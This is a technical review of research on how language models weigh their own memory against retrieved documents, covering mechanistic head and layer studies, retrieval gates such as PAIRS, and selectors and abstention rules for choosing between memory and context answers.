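Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening a few attention heads that favoured the true answer made GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B give that answer about half the time. These heads may detect falsehoods, or they may just discourage copying.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, separated the two explanations by putting the true answer in the first sentence. Strengthening the same heads tenfold then made both models give the true answer less often, below 70% of the time. The heads therefore suppress copying whether the text is right or wrong. In RAG, strengthening them would help in resistance cases but make the model less likely to repeat a correct document.

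The roles also depend on the subject. In Pythia-6.9B, one head in layer 24 favoured the false statement when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a search for influential heads could easily miss it. In a second reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found much weaker specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B than in the two older models.

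### Heads that switch sides

The strongest evidence against fixed roles for attention heads comes from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025). Its test set, ParaConflict, covers six kinds of fact. Each kind is tested with no false statement, with one false sentence, and with a fluent passage supporting the false answer. Li, Chen and Tong switched off heads in Gemma-2b and recorded how the probability of the false capital changed.

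When the context was a single false sentence, removing any one of the four most influential heads raised the probability of the false answer by 0.11 to 0.18. (The paper calls these four "context heads", but by Jin and colleagues' definition, heads whose removal makes the context answer more likely are memory heads.) When the context was a false passage, removing two of the four instead lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13. Both tests used the same kind of country and false capital, so the form of the surrounding text was enough to reverse the effect of these two heads.

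Edits to several heads also interfered with each other. With a false passage, the unchanged model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24. Switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though removing each of them alone helped. Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, which may then behave differently than when the researchers measured them.

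Li and colleagues explain how one head can serve both sources with a two-layer toy model. Its second-layer head attends to "Lyon" with strength $C_1$ and copies it with strength $C_3$. It also attends to "France" with strength $C_2$ and writes the associated answer, Paris, with strength $C_4$. Attention weights grow exponentially with attention strength, so the model answers Paris when

$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

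and Lyon otherwise. They prove that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified network. This makes shared heads plausible in real models without showing how common they are.

Their method, JuICE, keeps only heads that help or do no harm under all three conditions. It then runs the model twice on the same prompt. The first run saves those heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them, so the correction comes from an unedited run. The table shows how often Gemma-2b gave the true answer, averaged over the six kinds of fact.

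| Method | No false statement | One false sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Head removal (Jin and colleagues) | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Head edits in a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Removing heads lowered Gemma's score by 17 points on questions with no conflict, while JuICE did not lower it. JuICE can also steer a model towards the context, and doing so raised Gemma's average on five tests of context use from 45.0% to 66.2%, but someone has to choose the direction beforehand. The figures in the table are high partly because memory was the right source in every conflict, and the same setting would presumably make a model reject a correct document.

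### Turning down the feed-forward layers

According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Sun and colleagues traced failures to use the context both to attention heads that lose the copied information and to feed-forward layers that add too much from memory. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed the feed-forward problem in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

The researchers first asked the model each question several times without documents and kept the questions on which one answer dominated. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then judged whether that answer contradicted accurate evidence. In each feed-forward layer, they measured the share of units with a positive activation. This share was higher in layers 20 to 29 of 32 for answers that contradicted the evidence. However, those answers came from memory alone, so the extra activity may reflect wrong memories as much as ignored documents.

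ParamMute sets the eight feed-forward layers with the largest gaps to zero. It then trains the model to give the right answer $y^*$ from the question $q$ and the document $c$, with an extra penalty:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - \log P(y^* \mid q, c) + \log P(y^* \mid q)\bigr)$$

The penalty disappears once the document raises the log-probability of the right answer by at least $\gamma$. The test used 7,318 correction cases from six datasets. On average, the share of responses containing the document's answer rose from 63.4% with ordinary RAG to 69.5%, and the share containing the memory answer fell from 10.9% to 6.2%.

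Most of that gain doesn't depend on switching off the layers. Training without suppression reached 69.5% and 7.0%. Adding suppression raised the first figure by less than a tenth of a point and lowered the second by about 0.8 points. The evidence on suppression without training is inconsistent. In one comparison, it scored 68.6% for the document's answer, well above ordinary RAG, but in another, its responses were less similar to the document's answer than ordinary RAG's were (0.63 against 0.81).

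The method also damages the model's memory. Without a document, suppression raised the model's perplexity on the right answer from 28 to 262, and after training it was too large to report. Higher perplexity means the model gives the answer a lower probability. Since every document in the main test was accurate, the results don't show how much this damage affects answers when retrieval fails. A second test, ConFiQA, uses deliberately false documents, and a higher score means the model repeats the false answer more often.

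### Measuring both sources at every step

Most of this work looks at one answer token, but a RAG system often writes several sentences. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, measured how much three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters drew on each source throughout the explanations they wrote. Minder and colleagues had earlier found a single direction in the residual stream that controls the balance between context and memory. Along a single direction, more of one source always means less of the other, so it can't distinguish a token that draws heavily on both from one that draws on neither.

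Islam and colleagues therefore learned two perpendicular directions, $u_c$ for context and $u_p$ for memory. They did this by patching activations from prompts that demanded only one source into prompts that allowed both. For a token with hidden vector $h_i$, the memory share is

$$\alpha_i^p = \frac{|u_p \cdot h_i|}{|u_c \cdot h_i| + |u_p \cdot h_i|}$$

and the context share is the remainder. Explanations usually began with more context and then drew on both sources, with memory slightly ahead. At the final answer, the models leaned towards context when the sources conflicted and towards memory when they agreed. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step reduced the memory component on three of the four question sets.

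On RAGTruth, a collection of RAG responses in which people marked unsupported passages, the average memory share was 0.54 for responses with such passages and 0.51 for the others. That gap is too small to help much in flagging individual responses. The share is calculated by comparing distances along two learned directions, so 0.54 doesn't mean that 54% of the content came from memory.

Changing the two components had a clearer effect. Without intervention, a larger Llama model classified 243 of 450 responses as containing unsupported claims. Reducing the memory component lowered this to 202, and adjusting both components lowered it to 193. Raising the context component alone lowered it to 221. The paper reports a p-value of 0.048 for that reduction, using Fisher's exact test, but the counts give about 0.16, so it could be chance. Sun and colleagues' method, which edits heads and feed-forward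 layers directly, had a larger net reduction, of 73, so the memory direction is probably only part of what produces unsupported claims.

### One pass or two separate runs

Memory and context leave distinguishable traces within a single forward pass, and researchers can shift the balance between them. But the evidence doesn't support dividing the network cleanly into memory parts and context parts. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) found no universal attention heads even for resolving conflicts within memory itself, and its edits worked less well on real people and events than on invented ones. An edit tuned on capital cities and single sentences may fail on company founders or full passages, which are closer to what a search engine returns.

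Nearly all the editing experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and many scored only a one-word answer. Specialisation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-2, so findings from GPT-2 may not hold for much larger systems. Outside researchers can't inspect or edit the activations of closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.5, and no one has explained in terms of activations why a change of instruction had such a large effect on Claude.

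Running the two paths separately avoids much of the difficulty. The memory path doesn't include the retrieved text, so no attention head can copy "Lyon" from it, whatever the head's role. Comparing the finished answers requires only ordinary access to the model, and the only additional requirement for mixing output probabilities is access to those probabilities.

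## Deciding whether retrieval is needed at all

A system can compare two answers before it searches. If the comparison suggests that the model already knows the answer, the system can skip retrieval, which saves a search and keeps misleading documents out of the prompt. A rule that decides whether to search is often called a gate. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model correctly compared the birth dates of Am Rong and Ava DuVernay from memory, then got it wrong after reading documents that gave only DuVernay's.

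### How PAIRS works

PAIRS, Chen and colleagues' system from 2025, builds its gate from two answers that both come from the model's own knowledge.

1. The model answers the question directly, in a few words.
2. In a separate prompt, it writes a detailed passage that answers the question.
3. It answers the question again, using its own passage as the context.
4. If the two answers are the same or mean the same thing, the system returns that answer without searching.
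5. If they differ, the system runs two searches, one with the question and one with the self-written passage, and takes the top five documents from each.
6. It scores these candidates and gives the best three to the model, which writes the final answer.

The scoring in step 6 works on vectors. If $\theta_1$ is the angle between a document's vector and the question's, and $\theta_2$ the angle between the document's vector and the passage's, the score is

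$$s(d) = \cos(\theta_1 + \theta_2) = \cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2 - \sin\theta_1\sin\theta_2$$

The score rises as the total angle shrinks, so it favors documents that are close to both the question and the passage. Adding the two cosines would more strongly favor documents that are similarly close to both, although Chen and colleagues argue that the sum might not capture this joint relevance. A document 30° from both texts and a document 10° from one and 50° from the other get the same PAIRS score, 0.5, while the sum of cosines is 1.73 for the first and 1.63 for the second. The paper's ablations don't test the sum, but they show that the formula beats a fixed quota of two documents from the question search and one from the passage search. Average EM on four datasets was 40.78 with the formula and 36.27 with the quota.

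### What the gate saves and what it costs

Chen and colleagues tested PAIRS with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six question sets. The table gives the EM for each set and the share of questions on which the two answers differed and PAIRS searched. The "always retrieve" column shows results for the same system without the gate, running both searches for every question.

| Question set | No retrieval | Standard RAG | PAIRS | Always retrieve | PAIRS searched |
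|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 17.27 | 34.84 | 35.14 | 36.61 | 74.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 21.55 | 29.19 | 26.99 | 28.48 | 69.1% |
| Natural Questions | 15.54 | 34.29 | 36.87 | 37.42 | 82.8% |
| WebQuestions | 17.67 | 20.08 | 23.08 | 22.00 | 78.6% |
| SQuAD | 10.54 | 28.99 | 28.85 | 30.00 | 86.3% |
| TriviaQA | 38.40 | 54.69 | 59.23 | 59.09 | 61.6% |
| Average | 21.16 | 33.68 | 35.03 | 35.60 | 75.5% |

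PAIRS beats standard RAG by 1.35 points on average. The two searches and the scoring rule add 1.92 points, but the gate reduces that gain by 0.57 points in order to skip about a quarter of the searches. With five documents in the final prompt instead of three, the lead over standard RAG shrank to 0.53 points and the loss from the gate grew to 0.78. On WebQuestions, the gate improved results by about a point, presumably because the documents there were often a distraction.

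PAIRS skips a quarter of the searches but runs the model about 3.8 times per question on average, compared with once for standard RAG. It runs the model three times before deciding whether to search, including once to write a detailed passage, and a fourth time if it searches. The extra runs could be worthwhile with a paid search service and a cheap model, but probably aren't with a local index and an expensive model.

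### Does agreement mean the answer is right?

When the two answers agreed, the agreed answer scored 50.50 exact match (EM), far above the model's 21.16 across all questions, so agreement is evidence that an answer is correct. PAIRS returned these answers without searching, but about half of them did not exactly match a reference answer. Some of those were surely correct but worded differently. Still, when Chen and colleagues retrieved documents for the same questions, EM rose to 53.49. When the answers differed, the system scored only 29.61 even with documents, so the gate seems to separate easy questions from hard ones as much as it separates known facts from unknown ones.

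The weak point is that both answers come from the same memory. The prompt tells the model to base its second answer on a passage it has just written, and models usually follow a fluent passage. If the passage repeats the mistake in the direct answer, the second answer will almost certainly repeat it too.

In the World Cup example, a model trained before July 2026 gives Argentina as its direct answer. The model also generates a passage about the 2022 final, and its answer based on that passage is again Argentina. Because the two answers match, PAIRS returns Argentina without running the search that could have found the PBS News report of Spain's win. This error is more likely when the model has a strong memory of the old champion.

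A small calculation shows how much depends on shared errors. Suppose a model gets a question right with probability $a$ on each independent attempt, and two wrong attempts give the same wrong answer with probability $c$. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2 c}$$

If $a = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, agreement makes the answer 91% likely to be right. If $c = 1$, the answer is 50% likely to be right, the same as without agreement.

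*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured $c$ directly. The study ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, eight times per problem, on five maths and science benchmarks. The weights were the same in both modes, so only the reasoning could account for a difference. Switching it on raised $c$ in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. For a problem that the model solves half the time, that increase would lower the chance that an answer given twice is correct from 77% to 67%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, but the remaining errors were harder to catch by asking twice. It is less clear whether the same holds for recalled facts, since most of these problems require working something out.

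In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models on factual questions and looked for wrong answers that a model gave 16 times out of 16. As models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while these consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A standard detector that measures disagreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

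Checking a model's answer against another model's might catch more errors than checking it against a second answer from the same model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. A second model wouldn't help with the World Cup question, though, because any two models trained before the final will both answer Argentina.

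### Gates that use other signals

Other gates compare answers only indirectly or not at all. Two studies by overlapping teams tested several of these gates on the same 500-question samples, using Llama 3.1 8B and the same keyword search. The studies are *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) and *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025). Each cell below gives the percentage of outputs that contain the correct answer, followed by the average number of searches per question.

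| Gate | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 / 0 | 63.6 / 0 | 28.6 / 0 |
| Always retrieve | 49.6 / 1 | 61.0 / 1 | 41.0 / 1 |
| Popularity | 49.8 / 0.92 | 63.2 / 0.15 | 41.0 / 0.94 |
| Token uncertainty (maximum entropy) | 50.6 / 0.73 | 65.0 / 0.22 | 41.4 / 0.99 |
| Trained classifier (AdaptiveRAG) | 49.6 / 0.98 | 62.8 / 0.54 | 41.4 / 2.34 |
| Ideal gate | 60.8 / 0.55 | 73.6 / 0.36 | 46.0 / 0.71 |

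An ideal gate searches only when the answer from memory is wrong, but no real system has that information. The ideal gate's scores imply that on Natural Questions, retrieval corrected about 16 of every 100 answers and turned 11 from right to wrong. On TriviaQA, it corrected 10 and turned almost 13 from right to wrong. A good gate could therefore improve accuracy a lot, but real gates achieve little of that improvement.

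**Popularity.** The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces this gate to work by Mallen and colleagues in 2023. Models know less about obscure subjects, so the system searches when a question is about one. Marina and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and trained a small classifier on them, which needs no extra run of the language model. The gate came close to the better fixed policy on each of the three question sets. It searched for nearly everything on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and for little on TriviaQA, where it still scored slightly below never searching. Popularity also doesn't indicate whether a fact has changed. The World Cup is a very popular subject, so this gate would probably skip the search there as well.

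**Token uncertainty.** These methods decide whether to search using the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. Systems can also use these probabilities to choose between finished answers. FLARE (2023) searches when the probability of an upcoming token is low, and DRAGIN (2024) also considers attention patterns (Su, Ai and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests, a simpler rule based on entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens, beat FLARE on all three question sets in the table with far fewer searches. But it avoided almost no searches on HotpotQA, whose questions need several facts, because the model was nearly always uncertain. DRAGIN had the best TriviaQA score, 66.6%, but it used two searches and four model runs per question.

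A newer version, *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025), needs only the first 20 tokens of a draft written without documents. It computes the gap $g_t$ between the scores of the two most likely tokens at each step, averages $e^{-g_t/3}$ over the draft, and searches if the average exceeds a threshold. Wang, Wei and Ling report that this works better than entropy, which is a poor guide to when to search if a model puts nearly all the probability on one token. With Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, the gap rule got 36.6% exact match and searched for 11% of questions, while the entropy rule got 28.8% and searched for 76%.

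That comparison has two problems. First, always retrieving scored only 24.8% in this setup and never retrieving scored 35.2%, so whichever rule searched less was bound to look better. Second, some of the gains are too large for the gate to have produced. On TriviaQA, the gap rule triggered a search on about 0.1% of questions, which could add at most about 0.1 points, yet EM rose from 80.8% to 83.8%. Something else must have differed between the runs.

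Self-RAG (2024) trains the model itself to signal whether to retrieve by outputting a special "Retrieve" token. If the token's value is no, the model answers directly. Otherwise, according to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), the system fetches several documents, writes one response for each, and scores the responses for relevance, support and usefulness. The benchmark *URAG* (2026) found Self-RAG more accurate than no retrieval on seven of eight tasks, but less accurate than a method called Fusion on six. Those scores reflect the whole procedure, so they don't isolate the quality of the decision to search. AdaptiveRAG (2024) uses a separate classifier to choose between no search, one search and several. On Natural Questions, it searched almost every time, and its results were identical to those of always retrieving.

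One difficulty in training a model to decide when to search is that the right decision changes as the model learns. *SAAS* (2026) addresses this by running the current model on each training question with and without search, then comparing the results to decide whether to reward searching. The two paths are used to train the decision, and the finished model no longer has to run both.

### Agents that search while they work

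Search agents face the same decision many times within one task, since after each page they can search again, open a link or answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes several attempts to train them to search less, including IKEA, which rewards correct answers more when they took fewer searches.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of searching without such restraint. Across nine models, adding search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But on questions with no good answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, the models correctly declined to answer 47.7% of the time with search, compared with 54.7% without it. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, accuracy levelled off after about seven searches while the cost kept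 rising. Searching too little carries the opposite risk, that a model will rely on outdated information. For example, the paper's own answer key gives Qatar as the host of the last World Cup, which was correct at publication but has been wrong since the 2026 tournament in North America. A model that searched today would be marked wrong under that key, while one that relied on old memory would be marked right.

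Agents also use memory to decide where to look. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 220 investment research tasks and tools for searching the web and opening pages. It counted a page as coming from memory if its domain had not appeared in any earlier search during the task. By that measure, 26.7% of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open came from memory. The rate was roughly half that for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, and below 5% for every other system. None of the 1,093 pages that Gemini 3.6 Flash tried to open came from memory. The remembered addresses were mostly sensible places to start, such as the US securities regulator's site, but they failed significantly more often than addresses found by searching.

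Some requests failed because the model had invented the address and others because the site blocked automated visits, so not every failure was an error of memory. Counting by domain also misses an invented page on a site that a search had already returned. The habit can't have hurt overall performance much, since Fable 5 scored highest of the nine models that used these tools. A bad address usually returns an error message, and the agent can then search instead. PAIRS gets no such message if it produces "Argentina" twice and the answer is wrong.

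## Choosing between two finished answers

PAIRS compares two answers from memory and retrieves only if they differ. Other systems retrieve for every question. The model completes one answer from memory and another from the retrieved text, and a selector picks between them. Most selectors need only the finished text, sometimes with token probabilities, so many of them work on closed models.

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang and colleagues named the goal of such a system "situated faithfulness", which means answering correctly whether or not the document is right.

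### The measure and its ceiling

Huang and colleagues asked each question twice, once with a document supporting the right answer and once with a document supporting a wrong one. Accuracy with true contexts, $Acc_t$, is the share of questions the system gets right in the first condition, and accuracy with false contexts, $Acc_f$, is the share in the second. Situated faithfulness is their mean:

$$SF = \frac{Acc_t + Acc_f}{2}$$

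If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly from memory, this mean can be at most $(1+a)/2$, because $Acc_f$ cannot exceed $a$. With 60% memory accuracy, the maximum is 80%. Always following the context averages 50%, since it scores 100% when the context is correct and 0% when it is wrong. Always trusting memory scores 60% in both conditions.

Where a real selector lands depends on how well it recognises right memory answers. Say it keeps a share $s$ of the right ones and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, whatever the document contains. With true documents it fails only by keeping a wrong memory answer, so $Acc_t = 1-(1-a)f$. With false documents it succeeds only by keeping a right one, so $Acc_f = as$. Then

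$$SF = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 + as - (1-a)f\bigr]$$

With $a = 0.6$, a selector that keeps 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones scores 68%. If its signal is worthless, $s$ equals $f$ and the score is between 50% and 60%, which is no better than ignoring the documents.

### Four rules

Huang and colleagues tested four kinds of rule on six question sets. Most of the false documents were machine-written, but one set, RedditQA, used real Reddit posts containing factual mistakes.

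- **Self-evaluation of the memory answer.** A second prompt asks the model whether its memory answer is correct. If the model judges it correct, the selector keeps it, and otherwise takes the context answer.
- **Evaluation of the context.** The model judges whether the document is correct. If so, the selector takes the context answer, and otherwise the memory answer.
- **A confidence threshold.** The selector keeps the memory answer if the model gave it a probability above some threshold, 0.5 by default. A variant applies the threshold to the context answer instead.
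- **Comparison of token probabilities.** The selector takes whichever answer has the higher average token probability.

Self-evaluation tends to be lenient. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B accepted 88% of its right answers but also 63% of its wrong ones. Its answers from memory were 69.7% accurate, so the formula above predicts a score of 71%. The selector scored 70.4%.

Training the model to judge its own answers made its judgements less accurate on unfamiliar questions. On ClashEval, their accuracy fell from 52% to 21% because the trained model called nearly every answer wrong. The selector's score still rose from 35.0% to 50.0%, because rejecting nearly every memory answer means nearly always following the context.

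The best threshold differs from one question set to the next. Tuning it on held-out questions raised Llama's average from 58.7% to 60.6%.

### ClashEval and the trouble with raw probabilities

The probability comparison comes from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a test built on conflicts with varying degrees of absurdity. GPT-4o wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. (The counts listed by subject add up to 1,278.) The researchers then altered the answers in the passages by set amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and distorting names to three degrees, so that Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

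When a model's memory was right and the retrieved passage was wrong, GPT-4o gave the passage's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Both followed the passage about 90% of the time when it was right and their memory was wrong. Models followed a passage less often when its answer was further from the truth or when they had assigned a higher probability to their answer from memory. Each 10-point increase in that probability lowered the rate at which they followed the passage by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

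Choosing the answer with the higher raw probability, as that second pattern suggests, favours the document, because probabilities from the two runs aren't directly comparable. With a document in the prompt, the model can copy the answer, so most context answers get a probability near one. A high value probably shows that the document states the answer clearly, which a false document can do as well as a true one. Without a document, the model has no text to copy from, and Wu and colleagues found that the probabilities of memory answers were spread almost evenly between zero and one.

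Percentiles correct for differences in confidence between the two paths by ranking each answer against others from the same path. In an invented example, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.85 from memory and Lyon 0.97 from a document. Choosing the higher probability gives Lyon. But if 0.85 is higher than the probabilities of 80% of the model's memory answers, while 0.97 is higher than those of only 30% of its context answers, choosing the higher percentile gives Paris.

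For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on conflicts, counting correction and resistance cases equally, from 61.5% without a selector to 69.3% with raw probabilities and 75.4% with percentiles. The model now lost 21% of resistance cases to the false passage instead of 61%. In exchange, it kept a wrong memory answer in 17% of correction cases, up from 4%, and for Llama 3 that share reached 38%. (The paper's own table shows half these error rates because it divides by both kinds of case together.)

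The gain only partly carried over to Huang and colleagues' tests. Percentiles helped GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B but lowered GPT-4o's average from 73.0% to 67.3%. One reason is that a percentile doesn't reflect the path's overall reliability. GPT-4o got 90.7% of TriviaQA right from memory, so even its less confident answers there were usually correct, yet half of any model's answers must rank below its median. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also lost 4.6 points on ClashEval questions, where its memory was right only 39% of the time.

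### Letting the model reason about both answers

Huang and colleagues also had the model itself choose, using two methods. The shorter method uses a single prompt, with the question before the document. The prompt includes a warning that the document may be untrustworthy and a request for the best answer. This method produces no separate memory answer. The longer method runs the model three times. The first two runs produce the memory answer and the context answer. In the third, the model recalls the facts behind its memory answer, checks the document against them, and makes the final choice.

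The table gives situated faithfulness averaged over the six question sets. The reasoning row shows the better of the two ways for each model.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 59.0 | 70.8 | 47.4 |
| Plain RAG | 51.7 | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Evaluation of the context | 63.5 | 72.4 | 53.1 |
| Self-evaluation of memory | 65.0 | 72.6 | 54.1 |
| Threshold on context answer | 53.2 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
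| Threshold on memory answer | 66.9 | 74.3 | 58.7 |
| Raw token probabilities | 58.4 | 73.0 | 53.5 |
| Percentiles | 61.1 | 67.3 | 56.0 |
| Reasoning, no extra training | 69.5 | 78.1 | 55.7 |
| Ceiling, $(1+a)/2$ | 79.5 | 85.4 | 73.7 |

Reasoning won on both GPT-4o models, and a plain threshold on the memory answer won on Llama. All three models date from 2024.

GPT-4o's headline gain is 24.2 points over plain RAG, but that baseline is easy to beat when half the documents are false. GPT-4o would have scored 70.8% by ignoring every document, and reasoning improved on that by only 7.3 points.

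Some of the gain also came from the wording of the prompt. On GPT-4o mini, the single prompt with a warning scored 68.9%, 0.6 points below the three-run comparison. In a pilot test with false RedditQA documents, GPT-4o mini got 78.8% right when the question came before the document and 46% when it came after, as it does in the plain RAG prompt. For a model this sensitive to the prompt, producing two separate answers may add little accuracy, although it still leaves a record of the disagreement.

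### Training the model to weigh the answers

Llama's reasoning often failed even when it had recalled the right facts. When asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, it recalled that he was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but the document gave Philadelphia. Llama wrote that it had no information about Daley in other cities, called the document detailed and well informed, and answered Philadelphia.

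Huang and colleagues' remedy, CR-DPO (confidence reasoning with direct preference optimisation), trains the model on pairs of its own arguments.

1. The model answers a training question from memory, and the researchers check the answer.
2. They tell the model which source is right and ask it to explain why. This gives the preferred argument, $r^+$.
3. They then tell the model the opposite and ask it to explain that. This gives the rejected argument, $r^-$.
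4. Training makes the preferred argument more likely relative to the rejected one.

Direct preference optimisation does the last step by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(r^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r^+)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(r^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$, here 0.1, controls how strongly the loss reacts to the difference. A second term directly raises the probability of the preferred argument.

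With the three-run method, CR-DPO raised Llama's score from 53.5% to 62.4%, higher than any of the rules scored. The average gain was 5.9 points on the two question sets left out of training. After training, the model correctly classified the Philadelphia document as false and answered Chicago.

Removing the written argument, so that training rewarded only the final answer, lowered scores by 7.5 points on average. Training the model to imitate good arguments, without pairing each with a rejected one, lowered them by 5.5. Arguments written by GPT-4o worked slightly worse than Llama's own, probably because they relied on facts missing from Llama's memory.

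### Later tests

In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran most of these selectors on open models from 2024 with 3 to 8 billion parameters. SABER is their own selector. The table shows accuracy averaged across correction and resistance cases, then across five question sets.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 53.5 | 51.8 |
| Self-evaluation of memory | 60.6 | 68.1 |
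| Evaluation of the context | 64.4 | 62.8 |
| Raw token probabilities | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Single prompt with a warning | 54.3 | 66.9 |
| Three-run reasoning | 56.5 | 54.6 |
| CR-DPO | 78.7 | 75.6 |
| SABER | 83.6 | 88.1 |

Three-run reasoning did worse than every rule on both models, which supports Huang and colleagues' finding that small models reason poorly about conflicts without training. SABER uses the model's internal activations instead of asking it for a verdict in words. It samples three lines of reasoning from memory and three from the document, has the model reread each one with a prompt to evaluate it, and records the activations. Two small predictors use these to estimate separate probabilities that the memory answer and the context answer are right. The researchers trained the predictors on labelled examples from the same five question sets, an advantage that the prompts and rules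 lacked.

Pham Van and Tran (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in *Don't Pick a Winner*. Their benchmark, GRACE, keeps each question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it. On questions it answered correctly from memory, Qwen gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time when the supplied facts were wrong and an ordinary single-pass prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge.

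One system first has the model write notes on what it knows, once in the ordinary way and five times with random sampling, and counts how often each note recurs. A small network assigns each note a confidence. The model then states what the context supports and what the model itself knows, and a trained selector picks an answer or declines to give one. The system scored 45.3 on GRACE, measured as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method.

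Closed models also differ in how they settle conflicts without a selector. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their memory answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. Gemini and the open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in their explanation to the user. Models sometimes flagged the conflict and still adopted the document's answer, most visibly Gemini and Qwen. *IRB* (2026) found reasoning models more reliable than others when memory was right and retrieval was wrong. Neither study compares selectors, so we don't know whether the rules or the models' own reasoning would choose better on the strongest current models.

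### Refusing to answer

A selector that must pick one of two answers has no good option when both are wrong. Refusal gives it a third. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and a refusal scores zero, answering pays only when the probability $q$ of being right satisfies

$$q - (1-q)L > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold is 50% when $L = 1$ and 80% when the penalty for a mistake is four times the reward for a right answer.

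Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, built 36,266 multiple-choice questions around this choice. The right response is to use both sources in 10% of the questions, memory in 30%, and the document in 30%. In the other 30%, memory is out of date and the document is false, so the model should answer "I don't know". To compare models fairly, they supplied the "memory" as text in the prompt, usually a passage that GPT-4-turbo had written. The test therefore measures how a model handles two texts more than how well it detects the limits of its own memory.

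Their system, BRIDGE, first estimates from the question how far to rely on retrieval, $r$, and on memory, $g$, with $r + g = 1$. It breaks the question into smaller queries and uses them to collect more retrieved and more self-written passages. A text-matching model then compares the passages. If the two sources largely agree, BRIDGE uses both. Otherwise it computes a trust score for each:

$$T_{\text{ret}} = r\,[S_3 + (1 - S_2)], \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = g\,[S_2 + (1 - S_3)]$$

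$S_2$ measures how well the new self-written passages match the supplied memory, and $S_3$ measures how well the newly retrieved passages match the original document. If memory has the higher score, BRIDGE answers from memory when $T_{\text{mem}}$ exceeds 0.5 and refuses otherwise. If the document has the higher score, BRIDGE answers from the document when $T_{\text{ret}}$ exceeds 1.1 and refuses when it is below 0.5. For values in between, it rewrites its queries and tries again, up to three times before refusing. With $r = 0.8$, reaching 1.1 requires $S_3$ to exceed $S_2$ by at least 0.375. All of these scores measure consistency, so a falsehood repeated in several documents can still score high.

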